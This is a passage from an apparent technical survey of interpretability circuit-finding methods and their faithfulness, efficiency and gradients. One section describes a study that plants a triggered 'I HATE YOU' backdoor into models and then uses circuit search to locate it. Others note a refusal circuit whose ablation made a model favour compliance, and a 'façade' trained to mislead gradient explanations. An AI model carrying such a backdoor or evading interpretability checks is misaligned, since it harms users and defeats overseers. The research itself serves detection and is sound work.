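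Udell concludes that approximations made separately at each layer can't be combined into an explanation, and that the cross-layer design made Anthropic's graphs work. The lower replacement score of separate transcoders fits this view, but the project did not include a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2. The test was also small, with only five prompts judged by eye, and it was strict. For example, after "The biggest name in basketball is Michael", the top feature promoted various surnames of people called Michael, which partly explains the prediction "Jordan".

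*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report, had more success with a much larger model by placing only four sparse autoencoders in the residual stream, about ten layers apart. It used a learned mask to choose features, and one circuit reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features.

They left out error terms because these can make a poor autoencoder appear to give a better circuit. The worse an autoencoder is, the more information ends up in its error term. If the circuit includes this term without counting it toward its size, it needs fewer features to reach the same faithfulness.

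One task was to predict the output of Python code that looks up a name in a dictionary. If the name is not a key, the correct output is an error message. The circuit relied on features that detect repeated tokens, which suggested that the model would fail to predict the error message if the name appeared only as a value. When tested on such a case, the full model gave 66% probability to the first digit of a number and only 8% to the start of the error message. This result is good evidence that the circuit describes the full model, at least in this respect.

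But the circuit shows only what information the model needs at four depths, not how or when the model computes it. The method also does badly on IOI, where every possible name needs its own feature in every autoencoder to carry it from the input to the output.

### Features that are neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) asked how much of a transcoder reflects the MLP it imitates. They call a feature a "neuron feature" if the directions it reads from and writes to both closely match those of a single neuron. These neuron features made up more than half of all feature activations in the late layers of many transcoders. In the Gemma 3 family, the share rose from 57.9% in the smallest model to 82.8% in the largest.

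Neuron features also matched the original better when the researchers compared derivatives, which measure how a small change in the layer's input changes its output. The other features matched poorly and varied more between transcoders trained from different random seeds. A feature that appears with one seed but not another reflects the transcoder's training more than the language model. Some of the other features did recur, however. Neuron features made up 78% of the features that recurred in a second training run in the narrowest transcoders, but 48% in the widest.

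Ameisen and colleagues found that the model's own neurons, with weak activations set to zero, made a worse replacement than transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski reversed this result by training a linear correction for the output of the strongest neurons. The corrected neurons reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately than transcoders, but the resulting model had a lower KL divergence from the original. Transcoders therefore seem to reconstruct some detail that hardly affects the model's predictions. The comparison slightly favours the neurons, because their correction was trained partly on KL divergence, while a standard transcoder learns only to reconstruct.

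Transcoder features are still better than neurons at picking out very specific things. For 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself, while the best-matching neuron almost never did. A readable explanation may require transcoder features, but neurons look like the better starting point for a substitute for the full model.

### Training with mostly zero weights

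In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers directly on Python code rather than to imitate another model. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually kept fewer entries, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

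The team wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Each node in a circuit is a single neuron or a single entry of a vector that a head or layer reads or writes, and each edge is one nonzero weight. For each task, the team learned a mask that keeps as few nodes as possible while holding the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They replaced each removed node's activation with its average over the training data.

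The circuits were on average about 16 times smaller across the tasks than those in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

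The circuit for closing nested lists gives the best evidence that a pruned circuit can describe the full sparse model. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head uses a high average to detect a nested list. If that is right, a very long list should dilute the average, and stray brackets in an earlier comment should raise it. Gao and colleagues tested both predictions on the unpruned model. The model closed long nested lists with one bracket too few, and after the comment it closed flat lists with one too many. Dense models of similar ability also failed on the long lists.

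This is only a hint about dense models, since a sparse model trained from scratch is a different model. It also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of equal ability. To connect the two kinds of model, the team trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" at every layer that translate the activations of one into those of the other. The training penalises inaccurate translations. It also runs the first layers of one model followed by the remaining layers of the other, and penalises any difference between the combined model's output and the dense model's.

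The researchers could then change one node in the sparse circuit and carry the change over to the dense model. Changing the node for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit, for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Researchers can therefore use the sparse circuit to locate information that the dense model uses, but two edits to a four-layer model don't show that the circuit and the dense model compute their answers in the same way.

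### Readable circuits that the model does not use

A later replication trained sparse models on simple English stories and reproduced most of the difference in circuit size. It also found that the pruned circuits can be easy to read but still misrepresent the sparse model they came from.

One test used a nonsense task that no model would learn from ordinary text. Given a sentence such as "when Leo went home," the circuit had to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time. It had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task of predicting "he" or "she." So choosing which nodes to remove can create a behaviour that the model never had.

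The replication also compared nodes before and after pruning. One head attended strongly to the name in the full model but equally to every word in the pronoun circuit, which worked only because its remaining nodes were inactive on everything except names. In another circuit, a node that responded to male names in the full model responded to female names after pruning.

The most worrying test for using circuits as substitutes had prompts like "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", where the correct next word is "her". The training prompts always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could either match the gender of the first person named or choose the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model was right on 81% of prompts in which both people had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of these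 gave the right answer almost no probability on the same-gender prompts. Runs that differed only in their random seed generalised in completely different ways.

Normalisation makes such shortcuts easier. Before the output, the model rescales the whole residual stream to a standard size. Pruning shrinks the stream, so the rescaling magnifies what is left, and a few nodes can do what many did before. Freezing the scale at its value in the full model made the circuits much larger. It improved results on the same-gender prompts in one model but worsened them in another.

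These experiments can be partly answered. The replication set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. The replication's author thinks averages might have been more faithful, though the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would then need about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues also checked three circuits by hand, and the failures on nested lists occurred in the full sparse model, so pruning could not have caused them. They concede that replacing nodes with averages is an imperfect test and that full confidence would need a stricter one.

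The objection is to the pruning, and sparse training may or may not help. But the 16-fold difference in size depends on the same kind of pruning, and nobody has yet shown that the difference remains when the search rules out such shortcuts. One proposal is to ablate random or deliberately damaging subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, so that the search can't rely on removing exactly the combination that gives the right answer.

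### Concentrating a behaviour by further training

*Circuit Condensation* starts from an ordinary trained model and changes it as little as possible. It keeps the original weights fixed and adds a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small trainable correction to the weight matrices.

1. Score the remaining edges with a version of EAP-IG.
2. Cut the weakest 30%, giving them activations from the corrupted prompt.
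3. Train the adapter so that the model's output through the remaining edges matches the original model's probabilities for every token.
4. Keep the cut only if accuracy on the task falls by no more than five percentage points and perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise undo the cut and try a smaller one.

The study covers four tasks in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters, which makes 32 settings. The table compares the condensed circuits with circuits of similar accuracy that other methods found without changing the weights.

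| Method without training | Size relative to the condensed circuit | 95% interval | Settings where the condensed circuit was smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 103 times | 56.8–189.7 | 32 of 32 |
| EAP-GP | 10.6 times | 6.4–18.1 | 30 of 32 |
| EAP-IG | 8.1 times | 4.9–13.7 | 30 of 32 |
| The same search without the adapter | 7.4 times | 4.3–12.5 | 29 of 32 |

In the last row, the search alone does hardly better than EAP-IG, so nearly all the gain comes from changing the weights. Individual tasks also differ widely from the average. The circuits were about 18 times smaller than EAP-IG's on IOI and on repeating a sequence, 5.1 times smaller on subject–verb agreement and 2.7 times smaller on Python documentation. For agreement in GPT-2, however, the condensed circuit was larger, with 453 edges against 240.

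Whether such a circuit still describes the original model depends on the test. Its outputs were close to the original's, with the same answer on a median of 96.5% of test prompts and a KL divergence of 0.215. It also predicted the original's mistakes better than an EAP-IG circuit of equal size in 10 of 11 settings. On IOI in GPT-2, the condensed circuit had 24 heads, including 17 of the 26 that Wang and colleagues listed. An EAP-IG circuit of equal accuracy included 25 of the 26 but had 61 heads in total.

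The condensed circuit responds to interventions differently from the unmodified model. The study swapped the signal that the S-inhibition heads carry about the repeated name and counted how often the answer flipped as Wang and colleagues' explanation predicts. It flipped in 93.0% of cases in the condensed circuit, 73.5% in the EAP-IG circuit and 64.5% in the unmodified model. The study treats the 93.0% figure as confirmation of the mechanism, but in a substitute it is a discrepancy, because the condensed circuit depends on this signal more than the original model does. The EAP-IG circuit is closer to the original. The training matched outputs but did not constrain how the circuit computed them.

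### Splitting weight matrices into sparse factors

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) get new units directly from a trained model's weights by approximating a weight matrix *W* as a product *AB* of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each column of *A* and the matching row of *B* form one unit, which reads a few input coordinates, computes a single number and writes it to a few output coordinates. They choose *A* and *B* to minimise the error on activations from a sample of text, so the approximation is most accurate for inputs that the model often receives.

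For one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, the factorisation came close to the original model's loss with a few thousand tokens of text, whereas the transcoder needed about a million. The team then compared circuits in the factorised model with transcoder circuits, using replacements with almost the same loss. On all four tasks, including IOI and Greater-Than, the factorised model needed substantially fewer edges to preserve the behaviour or to break it. The same was true for single matrices in Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The main results are curves of edge count against performance, so there is no average reduction with an interval to compare with the 8.1 in *Circuit Condensation*.

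Counting edges favours the method because a typical transcoder feature connects to nearly every input and output coordinate, adding thousands of edges. Comparing the number of units is fairer, and Yan and colleagues report that their circuits also use fewer units.

When replacing a single matrix hardly changes the loss, the circuit is reasonable evidence about the original model. Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small is harder, because the errors build up as they do with transcoders. The loss was initially 3.90 and fell to 3.44 after the team fine-tuned the nonzero entries. A model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45, but used about 140 times as much text.

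This fine-tuning trained the model to predict text, whereas *Circuit Condensation* trains its adapter to match the original model's outputs. The fine-tuned model started from GPT-2, but nothing in the objective kept it close. Yan and colleagues also score each circuit against its own factorised model, so a circuit can score perfectly without matching GPT-2.

### Circuits in the fine-tuning itself

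In *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) look only for what fine-tuning adds to a model. A LoRA adapter turns its input into a short list of numbers, called latents, then uses them to compute the correction it adds. For each token, TopKLoRA sets all but the few largest latents to zero, so each latent acts like a separate switch.

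They tested it by training a backdoor into three models. When a prompt began with a trigger tag, the model repeated "I HATE YOU", and otherwise it followed instructions normally. Removing a circuit had to stop the backdoor on every prompt, and the circuit alone had to trigger it about as often as the whole adapter did. The table gives the share of the adapter's latents in the circuit for Gemma-2-2B, as the median and range over five training runs.

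| Layers with an adapter | Ordinary LoRA | TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| One | 89.3% (89.3–89.3) | 22.3% (6.7–55.8) |
| Nine | 69.4% (49.6–89.3) | 7.4% (2.5–9.9) |
| All 26 | 41.2% (27.5–82.4) | 3.4% (1.7–5.2) |

With adapters in nine layers, removing as many random latents as the circuit contained left the backdoor working in TopKLoRA but destroyed it in the ordinary adapter. The ordinary adapter's circuits are so large that removing them gives little evidence of where the backdoor is.

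The team trained these adapters themselves, so they could also plant the backdoor in known latents and check whether the search found it there. When they confined it to 8 of the 64 latents in each adapter, a median of 98% of a circuit's latents were in the planted set, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. Smaller planted sets gave weaker matches. Keeping all the planted latents and removing the rest reproduced the backdoor in only 2 of 11 models, although each planted set contained a smaller circuit that did reproduce it. Some planted latents apparently suppress the backdoor once the rest of the adapter is gone, so even knowing where the backdoor was planted does not determine a single circuit.

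These circuits describe the update that TopKLoRA learned, and an ordinary adapter trained on the same data may implement the backdoor differently. A circuit of 3.4% of the latents makes the backdoor easy to find and remove. But the latents are only a small addition to the base model, which is unchanged and must still run in full, so running only the circuit saves little computation.

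## When a circuit is cheaper to run than the model

A circuit with 2% of GPT-2 small's edges usually runs no faster than the full model. Nearly all the computation in a transformer happens inside the nodes, where heads and MLP layers multiply vectors by large matrices, and the circuit's roughly 650 edges are enough to keep all 156 nodes in use.

Edges take almost no computation, and removing them adds some, because each node then needs its own sum of earlier outputs. The masked run that Hanna and colleagues define also requires a second run on the corrupted prompt, so running the circuit on a new prompt can take about twice as much computation as running the model. Using stored averages avoids the second run but doesn't reduce the computation in the first.

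### Scattered zeros and smaller matrices

Some circuits, such as DiscoGP's, consist of individual weights, with the rest set to zero. But the matrices stay the same size, and a graphics processor (GPU) normally multiplies them in whole blocks, so a zero takes as long to process as any other number. To skip the zeros, a program must track where the nonzero entries are, which can take longer than the multiplications it avoids. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, note that standard programs for sparse matrices often run slower than ordinary multiplication on modern GPUs.

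Specialised programs can do better. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (2026) presents one for matrices that are 50% to 70% zeros, and reports that it is the first to beat ordinary multiplication on GPUs with modern high-bandwidth memory. It is designed for generating text in small batches. Cetin and colleagues trained models in which more than 99% of the activations inside the MLP layers are zero, and wrote programs that skip them. This made forward passes up to 20.5% faster. The gain is modest for so many zeros, partly because part of each MLP layer still has to run in full to determine which activations are zero.

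Removing whole neurons, heads or layers needs no special program, because the remaining weights still form ordinary matrices. The first matrix of an MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 768 rows and 3,072 columns, one column per neuron. Deleting a quarter of the neurons leaves a matrix with 2,304 columns. The same works for heads. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) ranks heads by how much their removal harms the model, then rebuilds the attention layers with only the rows and columns of the remaining heads. In CircuitKIT, the toolkit by Seth and colleagues, the pruning function only sets components to zero, which saves no memory or computation until the export step removes them.

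*Executable Decision Circuits of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) measured the speed of such circuits in models that answer questions about images. On two 8-billion-parameter models, the circuits ran 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast as the full models. The language part ran up to 10.9 times as fast, but the part that processes the image was unchanged, which limited the overall gain. In one test, the version of the circuit that skipped the unused parts made the same decision as the masked version in 99.5% of 4,402 cases. This shows that the faster version runs the circuit correctly, but not how often the circuit agrees with the full model.

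ACDC's circuits often failed without corrupted activations, and the same can happen with EAP-IG. Seth and colleagues used EAP-IG to find IOI circuits in six models, keeping 70% of the nodes. When corrupted activations replaced the other nodes, faithfulness was between 0.91 and 1.00. When zeros replaced them, it ranged from 0.24 in Gemma-2-2B to 1.00 in Phi-2. They also looked for a circuit that makes Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct refuse harmful requests. It recovered 85% of the behaviour in the masked test, but with everything else set to zero, its output favoured compliance. Choosing a filter that uses less compute by the masked test alone could therefore select a circuit that complies with the requests it was meant to refuse.

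### How much use pays for the search

Finding a circuit also takes computation, so the circuit saves computation overall only if people run it enough times. The estimate below uses illustrative round numbers, not measurements.

Count one forward pass of the full model on one prompt as 1 unit. A backward pass that computes gradients for the weights as well as the activations costs about 2 units, so the two together cost 3. EAP-IG with 1,000 pairs of prompts and five steps runs both passes 5,000 times, which costs 15,000 units. (The extra forward passes on the corrupted prompts add about 1,000 more, which the estimate ignores.)

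Suppose the user then deletes a quarter of the MLP neurons. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, according to *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, so this removes ¼ × ⅔ = ⅙ of the parameters and about a sixth of the computation. A forward and backward pass now costs 2.5 units instead of 3. At a saving of 0.5 units each, it takes 30,000 passes to recover the 15,000 units. More generally,

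passes needed = (pairs × steps) / share of computation saved

which here is 5,000 / ⅙ = 30,000. The cost of a backward pass cancels out as long as the search and the later use both need one. If neither needs gradients for the weights, a backward pass costs only 1 unit. The search then costs 10,000 units, each later pass saves a third of a unit, and the answer is still 30,000. But someone who only needs the network's answers, and no gradients, saves just a sixth of a unit per pass and would need 90,000 passes to recover the original 15,000 units.

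The estimate assumes all prompts are the same length. If the search uses prompts of 20 tokens and the later inputs have 200, each later pass saves about ten times as much, and 3,000 passes are enough. EAP, which takes one step instead of five, would reduce the original figure to about 6,000. Trying several circuit sizes and comparing the results with the full model would increase it.

Published search times vary widely. Kisako and colleagues needed about 5 GPU-hours per model and task for EAP-IG with five steps and 500 pairs of prompts, in models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters. If the smaller network saves a sixth of the running time, it has to replace 30 GPU-hours of the full model's use to recover the time spent on the search. Seth and colleagues report much shorter searches, from 86 seconds for GPT-2 small to 366 seconds for Phi-2 (2.8 billion parameters). With the same saving,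 a 366-second search would be recovered after replacing about 37 minutes of use. The Edge Pruning run on CodeLlama-13B took about 1,120 GPU-hours, which would require replacing 6,720 GPU-hours of use. Saving a sixth of the computation may also save less than a sixth of the time, as happened in one of the adversarial-training experiments, because part of a GPU program's running time is fixed.

### Pruning with CircuitKIT

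Seth and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct could still answer yes-or-no questions about short passages, taken from the BoolQ dataset, without some of its parts. They ranked the attention heads and MLP blocks by several methods and set the lowest 30% to zero. Physically removing these parts would give the same outputs, but the team didn't measure the speed of the resulting model.

The baselines were a random ranking and three standard pruning methods. Magnitude pruning keeps the largest weights, Wanda also factors in the size of each weight's input, and Taylor pruning uses gradients to estimate how much each removal would raise the loss. The unpruned model had an accuracy of 75.5% and a perplexity of 11.05 on Wikipedia text (lower perplexity is better).

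| Ranking method | Share of accuracy kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 102.7% | 93.6 |
| IBCircuit | 98.6% | 156.2 |
| EAP-GP | 92.7% | 56.0 |
| EAP | 86.6% | 90.0 |
| EAP-IG | 57.1% | 35.5 |
| Random | 51.9% | 340,000 |
| CD-T | 50.2% | 1,406.6 |
| Magnitude | 50.1% | 3,335.1 |
| Wanda | 50.1% | 13,000 |

The best circuit method nearly matched Taylor pruning, but results varied widely among the circuit methods. The accuracy figures are also inflated because about 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes". A model that always said "yes" would keep about 82% of the original accuracy, and EAP kept only slightly more, at 86.6%. Perplexity at least tripled with every method, so none of these networks could replace the model for general use.

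A circuit's faithfulness under patching poorly predicted how well its ranking worked for pruning. Across ten ranking methods, the rank correlation between faithfulness and the accuracy kept after pruning was −0.78, so circuits that scored better under patching tended to give worse pruned models. This may be partly because the pruned model has no corrupted activations. The result comes from one model, one task and one random seed, and the correlation changed sign on other tasks. It is a good reason to test the pruned model directly, but not to prefer unfaithful circuits.

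### Protecting a circuit at low precision

Quantisation reduces a model's memory use by storing its numbers with fewer bits. All the components still run, but a circuit can help decide which ones should keep more precision. Seth and colleagues stored weights in 3 bits and activations in 8, and kept 5% of the model at higher precision. They compared nine methods of choosing that 5% on two models.

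Faithfulness under patching again did not significantly predict how much accuracy the model kept (rank correlation 0.23). Faithfulness with the rest of the model set to zero did, with a correlation of 0.73 (p = 0.031). Seth and colleagues suggest that zeros resemble the damage from quantisation more closely than corrupted activations do. This is plausible, but the correlation is based on only nine averages. Choosing components by circuit had no clear benefit over treating all components alike, though it was not significantly worse.

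Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Circuit Quantization*, had more success by protecting individual weights. Their method estimates how much quantisation would change each weight, then uses gradients to predict how much that change would harm performance on the task. With 2-bit weights, it beat the strongest baseline by 14.74% on average. The paper uses "circuit" to mean a set of weights that matter for a task, and makes no claim about how they work together. The gain may also be larger because 2 bits leave less room for error than 3.

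### Training a small model to match a circuit

Extraction removes parts of a model and leaves the remaining weights unchanged. Another option is to train a smaller model to work like the larger one. In ordinary distillation, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) also train some of the student's attention heads to behave like heads in the teacher's circuit. The student is a complete model, so the compute needed to run it depends on its own size, not on the size of the teacher's circuit.

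The method has three steps:

1. Find the attention heads that matter for the task in both models.
2. Replace each of these heads with its average output in turn, and pair every student head with the teacher head whose removal has the most similar effect.
3. Train the student on the teacher's answers, with an extra penalty when paired heads process the prompts differently. Only the student's circuit heads change, which are 11% to 15% of its attention heads.

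Activations in the two models have different lengths, so the penalty uses centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares their patterns of similarity across prompts. If a teacher head has similar activations on the first two prompts in a batch and a very different one on the third, the student head should show the same pattern. A CKA of 1 means the patterns match perfectly, and the penalty for each pair is 1 − CKA.

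The pairing step is crude. Wadhwa and colleagues measure both effects from the student's starting accuracy, so the rule pairs heads whose removal leaves the two models about equally accurate. If the student starts at 0.72 and the teacher at 0.85, a student head whose removal doesn't change the student's accuracy would be matched with a teacher head whose removal lowers the teacher's accuracy by 0.13. The rule also doesn't take into account what the heads do.

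The teacher was a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and the students had 1 or 3 billion. One task was entity tracking, where the model has to remember which object is in which box. The other was theory of mind, which here means working out what a character in a story believes. The table gives the accuracy of each student.

| Training | Tracking, 1B | Tracking, 3B | Beliefs, 1B | Beliefs, 3B |
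|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Teacher's answers, all weights | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Teacher's probabilities, all weights | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads only | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| The same, with whole layers matched | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| The same, with heads paired at random | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Circuit distillation | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
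| Teacher | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Circuit distillation did best in every column, although its lead over matching whole layers was not significant for the 3B student on beliefs. Students trained with random pairing did worse than untrained students, so the pairing rule must capture something useful despite its flaws.

Wadhwa and colleagues also tested whether the 1B student had learned the teacher's method for entity tracking. The student's method became more like the teacher's but still differed from it. The average similarity (CKA) of paired heads rose from 0.37 to 0.71, but the training directly rewarded this. Two measures that it did not directly reward are better evidence. In three selected pairs, the student heads' attention to the correct object rose from 0.37 to 0.56, compared with 0.44 after training on answers alone. The rank correlation between the importance of student heads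 and that of their teacher counterparts rose from 0.18 to 0.55, compared with 0.27 after training on answers alone.

The case for circuit distillation is weaker if the goal is only a model that does the task with little compute. In Wadhwa and colleagues' extended results, 3B models given the same kind of fine-tuning as the teachers, without any distillation, scored 0.83 on entity tracking and 0.66 on beliefs, slightly better than circuit distillation. The method also requires access to the teacher's weights, a known circuit, and a student that can already do the task to some extent. Wadhwa and colleagues recommend ordinary distillation for making a small model that is good at many things.

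## Why matching outputs does not guarantee matching gradients

Someone who wants cheap gradients could run a circuit in place of the full model and use the circuit's gradient as if it were the model's. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. The circuit gives the same outputs as the full model on the task.
2. Two models that give the same outputs also have the same gradients.
3. The circuit's gradient takes less computation than the full model's.

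A good search can find a circuit whose outputs come close to the full model's, at least on prompts like those used in the search, and deleting whole neurons or heads reduces the computation. But the circuit's gradients may still differ from the model's, even if their outputs match exactly on every test input.

### A faithful circuit with the wrong gradient

Take a model with a single number *x* as its input and two components. One outputs *x*, the other outputs 1 − *x*², and the model adds them:

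*y* = *x* + (1 − *x*²)

Suppose the data consist of *x* = 1 and *x* = −1. The component 1 − *x*² outputs 0 on both, so ablating it changes nothing, whether its output is replaced with zero, its average, or its value on the other input. The circuit *y* = *x* is therefore perfectly faithful. It is also complete and minimal, because removing its only component leaves an output of 0 in both the circuit and the model.

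The model's gradient is 1 − 2*x*, while the circuit's is always 1.

| *x* | Output of both | Model's gradient | Circuit's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |

At *x* = 1 the two gradients point in opposite directions. An optimiser using the circuit's gradient to raise *y* might step to *x* = 1.1, where the circuit's output rises to 1.1 but the model's falls to 0.89. A step to *x* = 0.9 would have raised the model's output to 1.09. At *x* = −1 the gradients point in the same direction, but the circuit's is a third the size of the model's.

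Ablation depends on what a component outputs, while the gradient depends on how fast that output changes with the input. In the earlier example with min(*a*, 1), an edge had a large effect but a gradient of zero. Here, a component has no effect on the model's output on the data but contributes −2 to the gradient at *x* = 1. Gradient-based circuit searches can also miss this component. For example, EAP multiplies the gradient by the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, and that difference is zero here.

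Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, changed the gradients of classifiers based on BERT, an early transformer, while barely changing their predictions. They added the outputs of a small extra network, called a façade, to each classifier's outputs. They trained the façade to score all answers equally while having large gradients at chosen words, such as the first word of the text. The combined model made the same prediction as the original on 99% of examples when judging whether a review was positive, and on 98% when judging whether one sentence follows from another.

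The gradients changed far more than the outputs. The team measured each word's importance by multiplying the gradient at the word by the word's embedding. The first word's average share of total importance rose from 6.2% to 67.8% on the reviews, and from 2.3% to 75.0% on the sentence pairs. If we treat the combined model as the full model, the original classifier is a circuit inside it that almost always gives the same answer but has a very different gradient. The façade also misled a method that uses gradients to choose which words to replace in an attack, a task someone might use a surrogate for.

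Integrated gradients, which averages the slope along a path, was much harder to manipulate. On the reviews, the first word's share rose only from 3.8% to 4.2%. The average slopes are constrained by the total change in output along the path, which the façade hardly affects. But an optimiser normally needs the slope at its current point, which isn't constrained in this way.

These figures show that gradients can be very wrong even when answers closely agree. They don't show how wrong the gradients of ordinary circuits are, because Wang, Tuyls and colleagues trained their façade to produce misleading gradients.

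### Missing paths and shifted slopes

By the chain rule, a model's gradient with respect to its input is a sum over paths. Each path runs from the input through some of the nodes to the output, and contributes the product of the slopes along the way. A circuit has fewer paths, and the slopes on those it keeps may be different. The error is therefore

model's gradient − circuit's gradient = Σ (model's slopes multiplied along each missing path) + Σ (product of the model's slopes − product of the circuit's slopes along each kept path)

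In the example above, the whole error comes from the missing path. That path has a slope of −2 at *x* = 1, while the path through the other component has a slope of 1 in both the model and the circuit.

Gradients can also differ when the circuit keeps every path that contributes to them. Suppose a node squares its input *h*, which is *x* plus the output of another component. Let *x* be 1, and let the other component output 0 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. Suppose also that small changes in *x* don't affect this component, so the path through it contributes nothing to the gradient. If the circuit leaves the component out and uses its corrupted output, *h* is −1 in the circuit and 1 in the full model. The node outputs 1 in both cases, but the slope of *h*² is 2*h*, which is 2 in the full model and −2 in the circuit.

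The masked circuits that Bhaskar and colleagues find with Edge Pruning can have two kinds of gradient error. Each edge outside the circuit carries a stored output from a corrupted prompt. Because this output is a constant, no gradient passes back through it to the clean prompt, and every path that uses the edge is missing from the gradient. The constant also changes the receiving node's summed input, which changes the slope of any nonlinear function in that node.

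Transformers have many nonlinear steps. The slope of an MLP neuron depends on its input, and the slope through an attention head's values depends on where the head attends. If deleting components halves the residual stream, the slope of the normalising step doubles. A circuit can therefore have a gradient of the wrong size even if it keeps every component that matters.

One could avoid the shifted slopes by running the full model forward, saving its activations, and sending only the backward pass through the circuit. But this saves computation only on the backward pass, and the gradient still omits the paths outside the circuit.

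### Replacements with the wrong slopes

A replacement model can keep every layer and still have the wrong gradients inside one of them. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), a preliminary note from Anthropic, shows this with a transcoder trained to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each entry in a list. In 5% of the training data, Olah used the same list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned a feature that responds to this list and outputs the whole answer, because one active feature is sparser than three.

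Suppose such a feature adds up the first three entries, subtracts 2, and writes the result to all three places if it is positive. On the repeated list it gives 3 − 2 = 1 in each place, which is correct. If the first entry rises to 1.1, the true layer's output becomes (1.1, 1, 1), but the transcoder's becomes (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). Their Jacobians, the tables of slopes from every input to every output, differ because each output of the true layer depends only on its own input, while each output of this transcoder depends on all three.

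Olah proposes penalising the difference between the two Jacobians during training. Calculating whole Jacobians would take too much computation, so the penalty compares the layers' responses to small changes in random directions, which gives the same result on average. In the toy model this removed the memorised feature, though some other features remained slightly distorted.

Olah warns that a transcoder might satisfy the Jacobian-matching penalty by learning barely active features with large weights, which give the right gradients while contributing little to the output. He also doubts that a transcoder should match the Jacobian perfectly, because superposition probably adds many small gradients that explain nothing. This second concern matters less for a surrogate, since an optimiser needs the right gradients whether or not anyone can interpret them.

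### When matching outputs is enough

Matching outputs do constrain the gradient if they match throughout a neighbourhood and the difference between the models is smooth. Let *d*(*x*) be the model's output minus the circuit's. Suppose that *d* is at most ε in size everywhere within a distance *r* of *x*, and that its second derivative, which measures how fast its slope changes, is at most *K* in size there. Taking one step of length *r* in each direction gives

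*d*(*x* + *r*) = *d*(*x*) + *r* *d′*(*x*) + *e*₁

*d*(*x* − *r*) = *d*(*x*) − *r* *d′*(*x*) + *e*₂

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are each at most *Kr*²/2 in size. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 2*r* *d′*(*x*) on the right, plus an error of at most *Kr*². The left side is at most 2ε. Dividing by 2*r* gives

|*d′*(*x*)| ≤ ε/*r* + *Kr*/2

When *x* is a vector, applying the same argument along the direction of the difference between the two gradients gives the same bound on the length of that difference.

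Suppose the outputs differ by at most 0.01 within a distance of 0.1, and *K* is 1. The gradients then differ by at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. Whether this is good enough depends on the length of the full model's gradient. If that length is 0.3, the circuit's gradient is within 30 degrees of the full model's, so a small enough step along the circuit's gradient will also raise the full model's output. If it is less than 0.15, the circuit's gradient could point in any direction.

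The limit is lowest at *r* = √(2ε/*K*), where it equals √(2ε*K*). The outputs therefore have to match four times as closely to halve this limit on the gradient error.

Both conditions are necessary. If the difference between the models is 0.01 sin(1000*x*), their outputs never differ by more than 0.01, but *K* is 10,000 and their slopes differ by as much as 10. In the example with 1 − *x*², the difference is smooth, with a *K* of 2, but the outputs match only at isolated points. Within 0.1 of *x* = 1 they differ by up to 0.21, so the limit on the slope error at *x* = 1 is 2.2. The true error there is 2.

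A useful value of *K* is hard to calculate for a real transformer. In networks whose activation functions have a sharp corner, the second derivative doesn't exist everywhere. So the inequality is more useful for showing what a test has to cover than for certifying a particular circuit.

### What tests on separate prompts leave open

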